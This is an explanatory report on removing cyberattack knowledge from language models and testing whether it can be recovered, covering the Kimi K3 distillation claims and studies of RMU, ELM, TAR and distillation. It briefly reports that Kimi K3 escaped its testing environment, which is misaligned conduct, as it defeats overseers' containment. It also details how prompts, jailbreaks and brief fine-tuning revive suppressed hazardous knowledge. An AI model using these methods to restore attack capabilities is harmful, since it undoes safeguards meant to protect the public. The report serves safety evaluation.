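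The Decoder suggests that the weakness may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two forms of one model, with additional safeguards in Fable 5 that block cyber tasks. Fable 5's outputs would therefore include plenty of programming but very few exploits, and a model trained on them might learn to program well without learning to attack software.

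If this is what happened, Kimi K3 is an accidental experiment in data filtering. The result is fairly encouraging, because it would mean that a model can learn programming from a much better model without learning that model's exploit skill.

But the distillation is only alleged, and The Decoder offers its explanation as one possibility. The assessment by UK AISI and CAISI doesn't mention distillation. The Decoder thinks their results support the explanation because the testers had to switch off the US models' safeguards to measure their skills. This shows that a distiller would have had trouble collecting exploits, but it doesn't show that Moonshot distilled anything. Fable 5's outputs could also probably have affected only the last part of Kimi K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16.

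A simpler explanation is that open models lag behind the best closed ones. UK AISI had earlier estimated the gap at four to seven months, and The Decoder notes that the new results fit this pattern. If US models' exploit skills rose sharply in the spring of 2026, we would expect a model a few months behind to score badly on exploits for now.

Anthropic's own results support this. Its Sonnet 5 earned 31% of the available points on ExploitBench and produced no full exploits, roughly the same result as Kimi K3, though the settings and scoring may have differed. Evidently, a model can do as badly as Kimi K3 even when it comes from the company with the model that is best at writing exploits, so distillation from a blocked source isn't needed to explain such a score.

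### Exploits are not the whole of malware

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and the simulated networks measure how well it can move through computers it has already reached. Writing malware to be sent as an attachment may require neither skill, because the malware may only have to collect files from the computer where someone opens it.

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic classes developing computer worms as a prohibited use, which it says people almost always want for harmful purposes. It classes developing exploits separately, as high-risk dual use, because some people have good reasons to do it. Yet the capability tests in the same part of the system card all concern finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CyScenarioBench, which Anthropic used for Opus 5, comes closer to testing malware writing, since some of its smaller tasks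 involve writing code and adapting an attack's payload to its target. But Anthropic reports only an overall success rate, so readers can't tell how well the model did on those tasks.

These results may therefore overstate how much specialised skill malware requires. Exploits for a modern browser are among the hardest things an attacker can write, yet Opus 5 did well at them without dedicated training. Writing a simple program that steals files would depend much more on ordinary programming skill, which no developer will remove from a model. Removing knowledge of attack techniques will probably reduce misuse less for that kind of malware than for browser exploits, although we can't measure the difference from these tests.

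To find out, researchers would have to compare a model before and after removal on practical tasks in a sealed environment, using harmless stand-ins for malware. They should score the parts that depend on attack-specific knowledge separately from the parts any programmer could do. A fall in WMDP-Cyber scores can't replace this comparison.

Moonshot's comparison did use practical tasks, but they were about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where leaving out attack material ought to matter most.

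## How to test whether removed knowledge can be recovered

Suppose a model scores 28% on WMDP-Cyber after unlearning. Testers try to bring the knowledge back to find out whether it is gone or only hidden. This test is easy to get wrong, because the score will also rise if the testers give the model the missing facts.

### The steps of a test

A thorough test could go like this:

1. Describe the attacker: what access they have, how skilled they are and how much they can spend.
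2. Choose the measures: questions about attack knowledge, and practical tasks that use harmless stand-ins for malware.
3. Run them on the original model and on the altered one.
4. Try to recover the knowledge by prompting, giving a little more help each time.
5. If the attacker has the weights, try fine-tuning as well, starting with a small budget and raising it.
6. Do the same to a model that never had the knowledge, for comparison.
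7. Report every method tried and what it cost, including the ones that failed.

How much of this testing is necessary depends on the assumed attacker. Shankar and colleagues report that most published tests assume a "black-box" attacker, who can only send prompts. That assumption is too weak for an open-weight model. Its developer should assume an attacker with more skill and money than a novice, because novices can use whatever a capable team has restored. The attacker's assumed budget should cover training text as well as computing time.

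### Choosing what to measure

Testers should ask for the same knowledge in several formats. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that fine-tuned models regained about their original accuracy on biology questions when they had to pick the letter of the right answer. The models, especially those altered with NPO, recovered less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers instead. A tester who used only one format could have reported either result, depending on which one they chose. The researchers recommend a table showing what knowledge the model reveals in each format, and tests that reflect how people will use the model.

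Test results can also depend on wording. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, found that small, harmless changes to the test data could produce results that contradicted claims of successful unlearning.

A low score can also mean that the model can no longer answer questions on the subject at all. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, check for this with 100 safe questions on topics close to the dangerous ones in WMDP-Cyber, and another 100 for biology. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and a human expert checked the cyber set. If a model also fails the safe questions, its low score on the dangerous ones doesn't show that the unlearning was selective.

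Questions alone won't show whether a model can help write malware. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning in models that act as agents, points out that many unlearning methods assume a question-and-answer test is enough to detect leftover knowledge. Testers could also ask the model to write a harmless stand-in for malware, such as a program that survives a restart of a test computer and leaves a text file there. They should run such tasks on machines with no outside connections, because a model can escape its testing environment, as Kimi K3 did.

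### Measuring the two models before any attack

The original and the altered model should face the same questions under the same conditions. Even then, one may handle the test format worse, which could be mistaken for missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword filter flagged. Each model gained about two percentage points on the stricter biology questions. The gap between them hardly changed, so the filtered model's lower score probably reflected missing knowledge.

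Testers should also apply the removal method to more than one copy of the model if they can. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that performance varied significantly between saved versions of an altered model even with the same settings, so a result from one copy may not hold for the method in general.

### Prompting with more and more help

Diamant and colleagues placed other text before each question and varied how close it was to the removed knowledge. They used passages from Wikipedia, the retain set and the forget set, as well as questions with answers from general exams, safe neighbouring topics and the test of dangerous knowledge itself. Including questions and answers from that test simulates a user who already knows something about the dangerous subject and wants the model to add to it.

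If a model recovers the removed knowledge when given unrelated text, that knowledge must still have been in its weights. This inference is weaker the closer the added text is to the answer. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated prompting method because its prompts often leaked clues or partial answers.

Leaks are harder to spot when a computer has optimised the prompt, because the result can look like gibberish. In an earlier study, a string of 100 tokens had raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on a biology test with about 1,300 questions. Feng and colleagues compared how much information the string could carry with how much those answers contain. It takes two bits to specify one of four options, and each token was one of about 32,000:

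information in the answers: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

capacity of the string: 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The earlier researchers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, but their method also compared the altered model with the original, which knew many of the other answers. The string could in principle have picked up some of those answers from the comparison, though this doesn't show that it did.

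Feng and colleagues then showed that an optimised string can raise the score of a model that has had no knowledge removed. They trained a copy of a small model on the biology test until it memorised the answers, then used that copy to optimise a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. I don't think this settles whether the string contained biology, because it may only have made the model better at multiple choice. In another of their experiments, a model given an optimised prompt scored 53.9% when it picked letters but only 26.3% when it had to write the answers. Either way, a higher score with an optimised string is poor evidence that knowledge survived removal.

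### Fine-tuning with bigger and bigger budgets

Testers should also start fine-tuning with unrelated text, which can't supply the missing facts. They can then move on to part of the removed material, and finally to all of it. At each stage they should try several settings, because a badly chosen one can make a model look resistant when it isn't. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) attacked each model at several training speeds and reported the most successful attack for each number of steps.

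The format of the fine-tuning text also affects how easily a model recovers removed knowledge. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from ordinary documents, then fine-tuned each on both kinds of text. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know how the developer altered the model may therefore underestimate what someone who does know could recover.

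### When the test supplies the answer

If a tester fine-tunes a model on mayonnaise recipes and it then produces one, this proves only that the model can learn recipes. It would have produced one whether the unlearning had hidden the old recipes or destroyed them.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in image classifiers. The researchers retrained a classifier without one of its ten classes of picture, and it scored 0% on that class. An existing relearning test typically raised the score to about 66%. The classifier had no knowledge of the class to recover, so all of this improvement came from the test. A new relearning test raised the score to only about 12% on the same pictures, but both tests raised it to about 85% on a harder collection.

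Feng and colleagues propose that testers add as little information as possible and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much an attack may add. They admit that their ways of measuring the added information are rough. Testers can also avoid measuring it, either by testing on facts they never supplied or by comparing the altered model with one that has nothing to recover.

### Testing on held-out facts

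Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and unlearning had removed the fact completely, the altered weights should not be predictably different. In symbols:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

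Y is the answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that have nothing to do with one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
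3. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the altered model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

One of the sets consists of events and the years they happened. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when *Pac-Man* came out. If training on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. This can happen because unlearning may have trained the model not to answer such questions in general, and training on T reverses that for V as well.

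The design depends on T being uninformative about V, which is easy to get wrong. An early version of Deeb and Roger's work used invented people with random birthdays, but a few names accidentally appeared twice with different dates. Retraining seemed to recover the birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays for two of the three unlearning methods.

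Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in a widely used set of questions about fictitious authors. They fine-tuned a model released before the set existed, so its original training data couldn't have included the answers. Training on some of the questions still improved its accuracy on others about different authors, presumably because it learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

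Testers can check for this by taking a control model that knows neither group, training it on T and testing it on V. For the corrected birthdays, the best of Deeb and Roger's many attempts at this scored 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best of many attempts will usually be a little above chance through luck, so testers should compare an altered model's best score with the control's best score, not with 25%.

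WMDP needs a lot of pruning to be suitable. Deeb and Roger started with 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity and removed those that tested a skill or seemed to rely on the same facts as another question. They divided the remaining 785 into five groups of 157, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Most of the removed questions were probably fine, but Deeb and Roger preferred losing good questions to letting answers leak from the training groups into the test group.

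Deeb and Roger also checked that the method could detect hidden knowledge that was known to be there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays had to still be in the first half. Training the model on some of the birthdays brought the others back. However, they warn that the method could still fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model.

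A bigger limitation for malware is that the design works for facts but not for skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that would be hard to split into unrelated halves. Practice at writing one exploit will probably make a model better at writing another, even if it never knew how to write either. Held-out facts can therefore show whether a model still knows the details of a particular tool, but not whether it has kept a general ability to write exploits.

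### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

For skills, testers can measure how quickly the ability returns. According to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), some studies count material as relearned once the model's prediction loss on it falls below a chosen threshold. But if this takes 200 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast or slow without a reliable baseline, which Deeb and Roger point out is usually missing.

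A model that never trained on the material provides a baseline for relearning speed. If the altered model relearns the material much faster than this model learns it, something left in the altered model's weights probably helped.

Lee and colleagues made this comparison with two small models, one trained on English and Korean text and the other on English alone. They first trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, on both languages, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. On an ordinary test, the Korean would have appeared to be gone. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

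They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only one. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated, so imitation hadn't caused the head start. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. This is encouraging for cyber testing because arithmetic is a skill rather than a list of facts.

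Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than fast relearning is that it remains. In *UNO* (2025), a study of models that generate images, the altered models recovered less on handwritten digits than a comparison model with no knowledge of the subject. Since they couldn't have known less than that model, the alteration must have made them harder to teach. A developer could do this on purpose without removing any knowledge. On faces, every altered model recovered more than the comparison model.

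The comparison model is also expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could be used as the comparison in biology tests of models the same size. Moonshot's unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't work for cyberattacks, because it has had more cyber training than the released version, and a comparison model should have had less.

A tester who can't afford a comparison model could instead teach the altered model both the removed facts and facts about vulnerabilities discovered after its training ended, and see whether it learns the removed facts faster. This would be a rougher test, because the newer facts might be harder to learn for reasons other than being new to the model.

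### Why teaching the model again still matters

Whether fine-tuning revives old knowledge or adds new knowledge matters for judging if removal worked, but it doesn't matter to an attacker. Misuse depends on how hard it is to get a capable model by any method.

Testers should therefore still run the attack that supplies all the removed knowledge, and report how much money, time and training text it takes, but they shouldn't present a success as proof that the knowledge was still hidden in the model. Suppose an altered model and a comparison model both take 17 hours of fine-tuning to reach a dangerous level. The developer can say that removal left no detectable head start, but a capable team could still make the altered model dangerous in 17 hours.

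Even perfect unlearning would only make a model as hard to teach as one that never had the knowledge. If such a model can be taught attack techniques easily, removing the last traces of them from an open-weight model won't do much to stop people who can fine-tune it.

However, someone who has text good enough to teach the model already has the information in it. Their main gain may be that the model can now apply the information, or that they can give it to people who would never have found or understood the text.

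### The recovery ratio

We can summarise a recovery attempt by dividing the score regained by the score lost:

recovery ratio = (score after relearning − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

Suppose a model scored 44% originally, 28% after removal and 40% after relearning:

(40 − 28) / (44 − 28) = 12 / 16 = 75%

So the model recovered three-quarters of what it had lost. A ratio of 0% means it recovered nothing. A ratio above 100% means it scored higher than it did originally, so the fine-tuning must have taught it something new. The ratio doesn't distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, so it is evidence of hidden knowledge only when used with one of the two remedies. With held-out facts, all three scores must come from V.

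Deeb and Roger use a different measure, the recovery rate. They divide the altered model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining, which accounts for any general benefit from the retraining. If the original model in our example stayed at 44%, the altered model's recovery rate would be 40 / 44, or 91%. But even an altered model that regained nothing would get 28 / 44, or 64%, so the two measures can't be compared directly.

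### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked, so each score is uncertain. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

At a score near 25%, this gives:

| Questions | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 1,987 (all of WMDP-Cyber) | 1.9 points |
| 157 (one of Deeb and Roger's groups) | 6.8 points |
| 128 (the size of Easley and Farquhar's sample) | 7.5 points |

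With 128 questions, a rise from 25% to 31% after fine-tuning could easily be luck. Deeb and Roger reduced the problem by running each test twice with different groups held out. Holding out each of the five groups in turn would use all 785 questions and reduce the margin of error to about 3 points, but it would require more fine-tuning.

The recovery ratio is less certain than any single score because it combines three scores. If we treat their errors as independent, the 75% in our example has a margin of about 17 points with 1,987 questions. With 128 questions, the margin is about 68 points, so the true figure could be anything from almost no recovery to more than complete recovery. Since all three scores come from the same questions, testers can narrow the range by comparing the answers question by question.

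### What a pass would show

If testers can't recover the knowledge, this is evidence only that it resists the methods and budgets they tried, and someone else may later find a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks can give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

O'Brien and colleagues list eleven studies, including their own, that fine-tuned models to bring out biology knowledge. The longest run in each study ranged from 8 to 10,000 steps. Eight steps can be enough if the knowledge comes back, but if it doesn't, we learn almost nothing about what an attacker could recover with thousands.

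A developer could reasonably report, "We spent $20,000 on fine-tuning with these kinds of text, and the model relearned no faster than one that had never seen the material." That would be good evidence that a team with a similar budget and similar methods would find little left to recover. It wouldn't apply to a team with better training text, or to a user who pastes a description of the technique into the prompt.

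## What prompting and fine-tuning have recovered

In tests on WMDP-Cyber, prompting has recovered little from unlearned models, but brief fine-tuning has recovered nearly everything. Doshi and Stickland tested both methods on two open-weight models in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They altered one copy of each model with RMU, which scrambles the activations when the input concerns the unwanted subject, and another with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changed outputs on the retain set.

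| Model and method | Original score | After unlearning | With the best prompt | After fine-tuning on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 41.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 42.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 47.1% |

### Why a different prompt can reveal hidden knowledge

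A forget set covers the unwanted subject in only some of its forms, usually English documents full of technical terms. The model learns to fail on text that resembles those documents. A question about the same subject in another language, in plain words, or in a poem may not resemble them closely enough to trigger the failure.

A longer conversation can have a similar effect, because a model responds to the whole conversation, not just the last message. If it has just answered five harmless questions, it is more likely to answer the sixth.

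A simple formula shows what these cases have in common:

chance of showing fact i = g × s(i)

Here s(i) is how strongly the weights hold fact i, and g, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much of the model's knowledge reaches its output. The value of g depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Suppose s(i) is 0.9 for a mayonnaise recipe. Before unlearning, g is 1, so the model gives the recipe 90% of the time. Unlearning cuts g to 0.1 for ordinary requests, so the model gives it 9% of the time. But if g is still 0.7 when somebody asks in verse, the model gives it 63% of the time. If unlearning had instead reduced s(i) to 0, no wording of the request would recover the recipe.

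Real models have no single number equivalent to g, but the formula explains why one successful prompt can recover many facts at once.

### What prompts have recovered

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early example from outside cybersecurity, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that replaced the books' particular names and ideas with generic ones. They released the model because they thought the best test would be for other people to try to make it reveal what it knew.

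In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. It scored 77% lower than the original model on Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, which uses GPT-4 to rate how familiar with Harry Potter a model's writing seems. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't close the gap, although this was a weak test because the original model also did badly in those languages. Prompts that had worked as jailbreaks on similar models raised the score modestly, and so did giving the model the first few lines of a book or a summary.

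When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, most of the difference between the altered model and the original disappeared. The altered model did slightly better on questions with short written answers. The familiarity measure gave higher scores to text full of Harry Potter terms. Fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid those terms, so it scored lower even though it could still answer the questions.

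Doshi and Stickland tried translating the cyber questions, rephrasing them, removing the technical terms, and putting five answered exam questions on another subject first. The results are less dramatic than they look. The largest reported increase, 1,750%, was for a copy of Llama-3-8B whose score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The scores are so low because a question counted as wrong whenever the model gave no usable answer. We can work out how often that happened from the accuracy on the questions the model did answer. For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, this was 39.8% before the best prompt and 37.3% with it:

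share answered before: 10.6 / 39.8 = 27%

share answered with the best prompt: 24.1 / 37.3 = 65%

The prompt made the model answer more often, but not more accurately. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, deal with this by giving a model the 25% it would get by guessing on every question it fails to answer properly. If we do the same here, the results change a good deal:

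before: 10.6 + 0.25 × 73 = 29%

with the best prompt: 24.1 + 0.25 × 35 = 33%

By this measure, the best prompt raised Llama-3-8B's score from about 26% to 33% after LLMU and made no difference after RMU. The model had some hidden knowledge, but these prompts recovered only a modest part of it.

Accuracy on answered questions is also a poor guide to what a model still knows. After LLMU, Zephyr-7B was right on 64.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 43.7% for the original. Unlearning can't have taught it more about cyberattacks, so it presumably answered only the easier questions.

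Diamant and colleagues ran a broader set of cyber tests in 2026. They used two automated methods that only send prompts, one of which builds up a conversation over several turns. They also used a method that needs the model's weights, because it uses them to work out which text to put before the question. Two of the unlearning methods are relatives of ones described earlier. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO that does without the comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad removes from each unlearning step the part that would interfere with the retain set. The results for Llama-3-8B, which originally scored 44.4%, were:

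| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Better of the two prompt-only methods | Prompt worked out from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.6% | 26.6% | 26.5% |
| ELM | 30.2% | 27.4% | 32.8% |
| NPO | 36.2% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| SimNPO | 27.6% | 26.6% | 38.7% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.6% | 32.8% | 40.0% |

The prompt-only methods helped in only one of the five cases, recovering about 31% of what the model had lost. The method that used the weights recovered about 73% in the same case. But prompts of that kind can raise a model's score even when nothing has been removed from it, so the 73% probably overstates how much knowledge was hidden. On Zephyr-7B, prompt-only methods gained at most 3.3 points.

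RMU looks the most robust in the table, but the RMU version of Llama-3-8B scored only 23% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Attack knowledge will be hard to recover from any model that can't answer ordinary exam questions. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B is better evidence, because it kept nearly all its general knowledge and recovery attempts still raised its score only from 30.4% to 31.8%.

Prompting has recovered much more in biology, although only after certain kinds of unlearning. Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods and found that seven held up under rephrasing, translation and added text. The exception was ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that it associates with expertise in the unwanted subject. Putting irrelevant filler text in another language before each question raised the score of a Zephyr-7B model altered with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with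 66.5% for the original model. Simple classifiers trained to pick out the right answer from the altered model's activations also did well when the filler was present. Since the filler can't have contained the answers, the model's weights must have.

Diamant and colleagues confirmed that ELM is fragile. In their biology test, a conversation of several turns raised Zephyr-7B from 26.6% to 54.1%. They also tried putting answered questions of various kinds before the real one:

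| Answered questions placed first | Zephyr-7B's biology score after ELM |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| From the test of dangerous knowledge | 39.7% |
| From safe topics close to it | 47.1% |
| From ordinary biology exams | 55.8% |

The examples closest to the dangerous subject helped least, though they should have helped most if the examples worked by supplying information. This suggests that the ordinary exam questions raised g and the dangerous ones partly triggered the mask again.

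It isn't clear why ELM's removal of knowledge was harder to reverse in cybersecurity, where the same kind of conversation raised Zephyr-7B's score only from 29.3% to 31.1%. The model started with less knowledge of cyberattacks, so it had less to recover, but it also recovered a smaller share of what it had lost (14%, compared with 70% in biology).

These automated tests may understate what a patient person could do. Deeb and Roger cite an earlier study in which people got past RMU by writing their own attacks over several turns of conversation, although RMU had resisted many automated attacks.

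### When the user supplies the missing information

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" to describe a model becoming able to help again because the prompt supplies the information that was removed. The conversation does not restore that information to the model's weights.

In terms of the formula, s(i) stays at zero, but the prompt supplies the missing information. This reverses the usual ranking of safeguards, because a model that has truly lost a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. The filtered biology models did so when O'Brien and colleagues gave them summaries of papers. If a model's knowledge is only suppressed, the supplied information may be suppressed too. RMU, for example, disrupts the activations for any text on the unwanted subject, whether the text comes from the user or from the model's memory.

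Diamant and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. When they preceded a question from the dangerous biology test with other questions and answers from the same test, models altered with RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad all still scored between about 24% and 28%. These examples gave the models neighbouring facts but not the answer. A direct test would give the model a document that contains the answer, then check whether the model could use it.

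Someone who pastes a description of an attack technique into a model probably wants a program that carries it out, which takes more than answering questions about the description. Whether the model can write that program depends mostly on its programming skill, which removal is meant to preserve. So the closer a developer comes to removing all knowledge of attack techniques and nothing else, the better the model should be at using the descriptions people paste in.

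A user who pastes in a description must first find it and recognise that it is relevant. A model that can search the internet can do both. A novice could state a goal, and the model could choose the search terms, read the results and write the code.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can inspect the user's prompt and the pages the search tool returns. It could block documents that explain attack techniques, though it would need a filter that can distinguish them from ordinary security advice. But people who run the model on their own computers decide what it can search.

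### What fine-tuning has recovered

The last column of Doshi and Stickland's results is the clearest evidence on cyberattack knowledge. They fine-tuned the altered models on a general collection of web pages that had no particular connection with cybersecurity, and every model returned to within a point of its original WMDP-Cyber score. For the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the recovery ratio was:

(41.1 − 10.6) / (42.0 − 10.6) = 97%

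Part of this recovery came from the model answering more questions, as it did with the prompts. But it still regained (41.1 − 25) / (42.0 − 25), or 95%, of its original lead over the 25% expected from guessing.

A few of those web pages may have been about security, but they are unlikely to have taught the models the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. The filtered biology models gained no hazardous knowledge from unrelated articles. The difference suggests that RMU and LLMU had left most of the cyberattack knowledge in the weights.

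Deeb and Roger's test provides stronger evidence that knowledge remains, though the evidence is less specific to cyberattacks. They retrained altered models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other removed facts that nobody could work out from the first group. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B, altered with RMU, gradient difference or training on random wrong answers. With each method, the altered model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, as long as unlearning had done little damage to its other knowledge.

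The 88% covers general knowledge, the dates of historical events, and a pruned set of WMDP questions that mixes cybersecurity with biology, with no separate figure for cybersecurity. It is a share of the models' original accuracy, not of the accuracy they lost. If the original model scored 60% and the altered one 30%, a recovery of 88% would bring the altered model to about 53%, regaining about 23 of the 30 points it had lost, or 76%.

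Deeb and Roger tested whether the models kept their knowledge because the unlearning was too weak, since a method that must protect the retain set can't change the weights much. On the historical dates, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still recovered most of the removed dates.

Removal worked better on facts that a model had learned late. For invented birthdays that a model learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate after removal was below 35% for two of the three methods. Knowledge from the last stages of training may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. This could help developers who want to remove what a model learned from cyber exercises late in training, but memorised birthdays are very different from skill at writing exploits.

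Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how little fine-tuning is enough to recover unlearned knowledge in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested only biology, using eight methods to unlearn it from Llama-3-8B. They then tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table covers six of the eight methods, and its last column gives the results of a conversation test, used to check whether the model still worked.

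| Method | Biology score after unlearning | With the best prompt attack | With the best tampering attack | Conversation score before attack (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
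| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The best attack recovered more than 30 points for every method that left the model usable. A single fine-tuning step on 64 examples added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Some of the fine-tuning text came from the forget set, so it could have taught the models a few answers. But the test has around 1,300 questions, and 64 excerpts from biology papers can't have covered more than a small part of it, so nearly all of the increase must have come from knowledge already in the weights.

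By contrast, the filtered biology models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. The two studies used different models and may have used different amounts of text per step, so we shouldn't take the ratio of 10,000 to 16 literally, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain.

Che and colleagues' results also matter to developers who never release their weights. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried private prompt attacks that the rest of the team hadn't seen, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. A developer can't try every prompt, but a short fine-tuning test usually gives a cautious estimate of what the untried ones could bring out.

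### Why so little training is enough

Suppose a model holds 1,000 recipes, each with its own strength s(i), and all of them pass through the same g. Training can stop the model from giving them out by erasing them, which requires reducing all 1,000 strengths, or by masking them, which requires reducing only g. Training tends to favor masking because it is a smaller change that lowers the loss just as well.

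If unlearning has deleted facts from a model, each one has to be taught again, but if it has only masked them, retraining on a few brings back the rest as well. Deeb and Roger found the second pattern when training on some facts restored unrelated ones. In their test with deliberately hidden birthdays, unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly restored it to 83%.

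Shankar and colleagues explain that gradient ascent can leave the model's internal representation of the subject largely intact, even though it reverses the goal of training. It starts from the finished weights and changes them in the direction that most quickly worsens the model's predictions, rather than retracing the steps by which the model learned.

The formula explains less well why training on ordinary web pages brings back the hidden knowledge. Unlearning may hide it through an easily disturbed adjustment to weights the model also uses for other things. Unlearning maintains that adjustment by penalising the model whenever it does well on the forget set. Later training includes no such penalty, so the adjustment may be lost as the weights change to fit the new text.

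More recent methods are still vulnerable to fine-tuning. Easley and Farquhar designed LIRA to withstand unfamiliar prompts, but they state that it doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model.

### Attempts to make removal last

Researchers have tried to solve the problem in three main ways. RepNoise trains the model to replace its internal representations of harmful text with noise, so that fine-tuning has nothing useful to build on. It reduces general ability only slightly, and the model still scores 7.1 for conversation. But Deeb and Roger tried many fine-tuning settings on a model provided by the method's developers and got it to score as well as a fine-tuned copy of the original. Che and colleagues brought their RepNoise model back to 65%.

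Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, prepares a model for fine-tuning by simulating it during training. In outline:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune the copy on the unwanted subject, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much the copy has relearned.
3. Adjust the model itself so that the same attack would have achieved less.
4. Train on the retain set to keep other abilities, then repeat with another simulated attack.

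The quantity to reduce is:

L = average over simulated attacks of [knowledge after the attack] + α × [damage to retained abilities]

RMU's loss, by contrast, depends only on the current model, not on what fine-tuning might turn it into. Accounting for fine-tuning means simulating attacks during training, which takes a lot of compute. If each simulated attack takes 50 steps, every update to the model requires at least 50 extra training steps. The developer also has to guess what attackers will do, because the training directly rewards resistance only to the attacks it simulates.

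TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' tests. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks had much effect, and the best attack of any kind brought the model only to 36%. But TAR had reduced the model's conversation score from 7.8 to 1.2, and its writing was often not fluent, so Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable". Jang and colleagues found that TAR withstood prompt attacks too, again with a loss of general ability. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own developers say one common kind of fine-tuning defeats it.

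TAR may have blocked relearning and damaged the model as a side effect, in which case a gentler version might be useful. Or the damage may have left the model unable to learn much of anything in a few steps. Gradient difference damaged its model just as badly, but that model still relearned, with its score rising from 25% to 67%. Damage alone therefore doesn't make a model resistant to relearning, which slightly favours the first explanation.

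Distillation takes a different approach. Lee and colleagues propose that a developer first unlearn the subject in the usual way, then train a fresh model to imitate the result:

1. Alter the original model until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. It may still hold that knowledge in its weights.
2. Start a new model with random weights.
3. Give both models the same text, and train the new one to match the altered one's outputs.
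4. Discard the altered model and release the new one.

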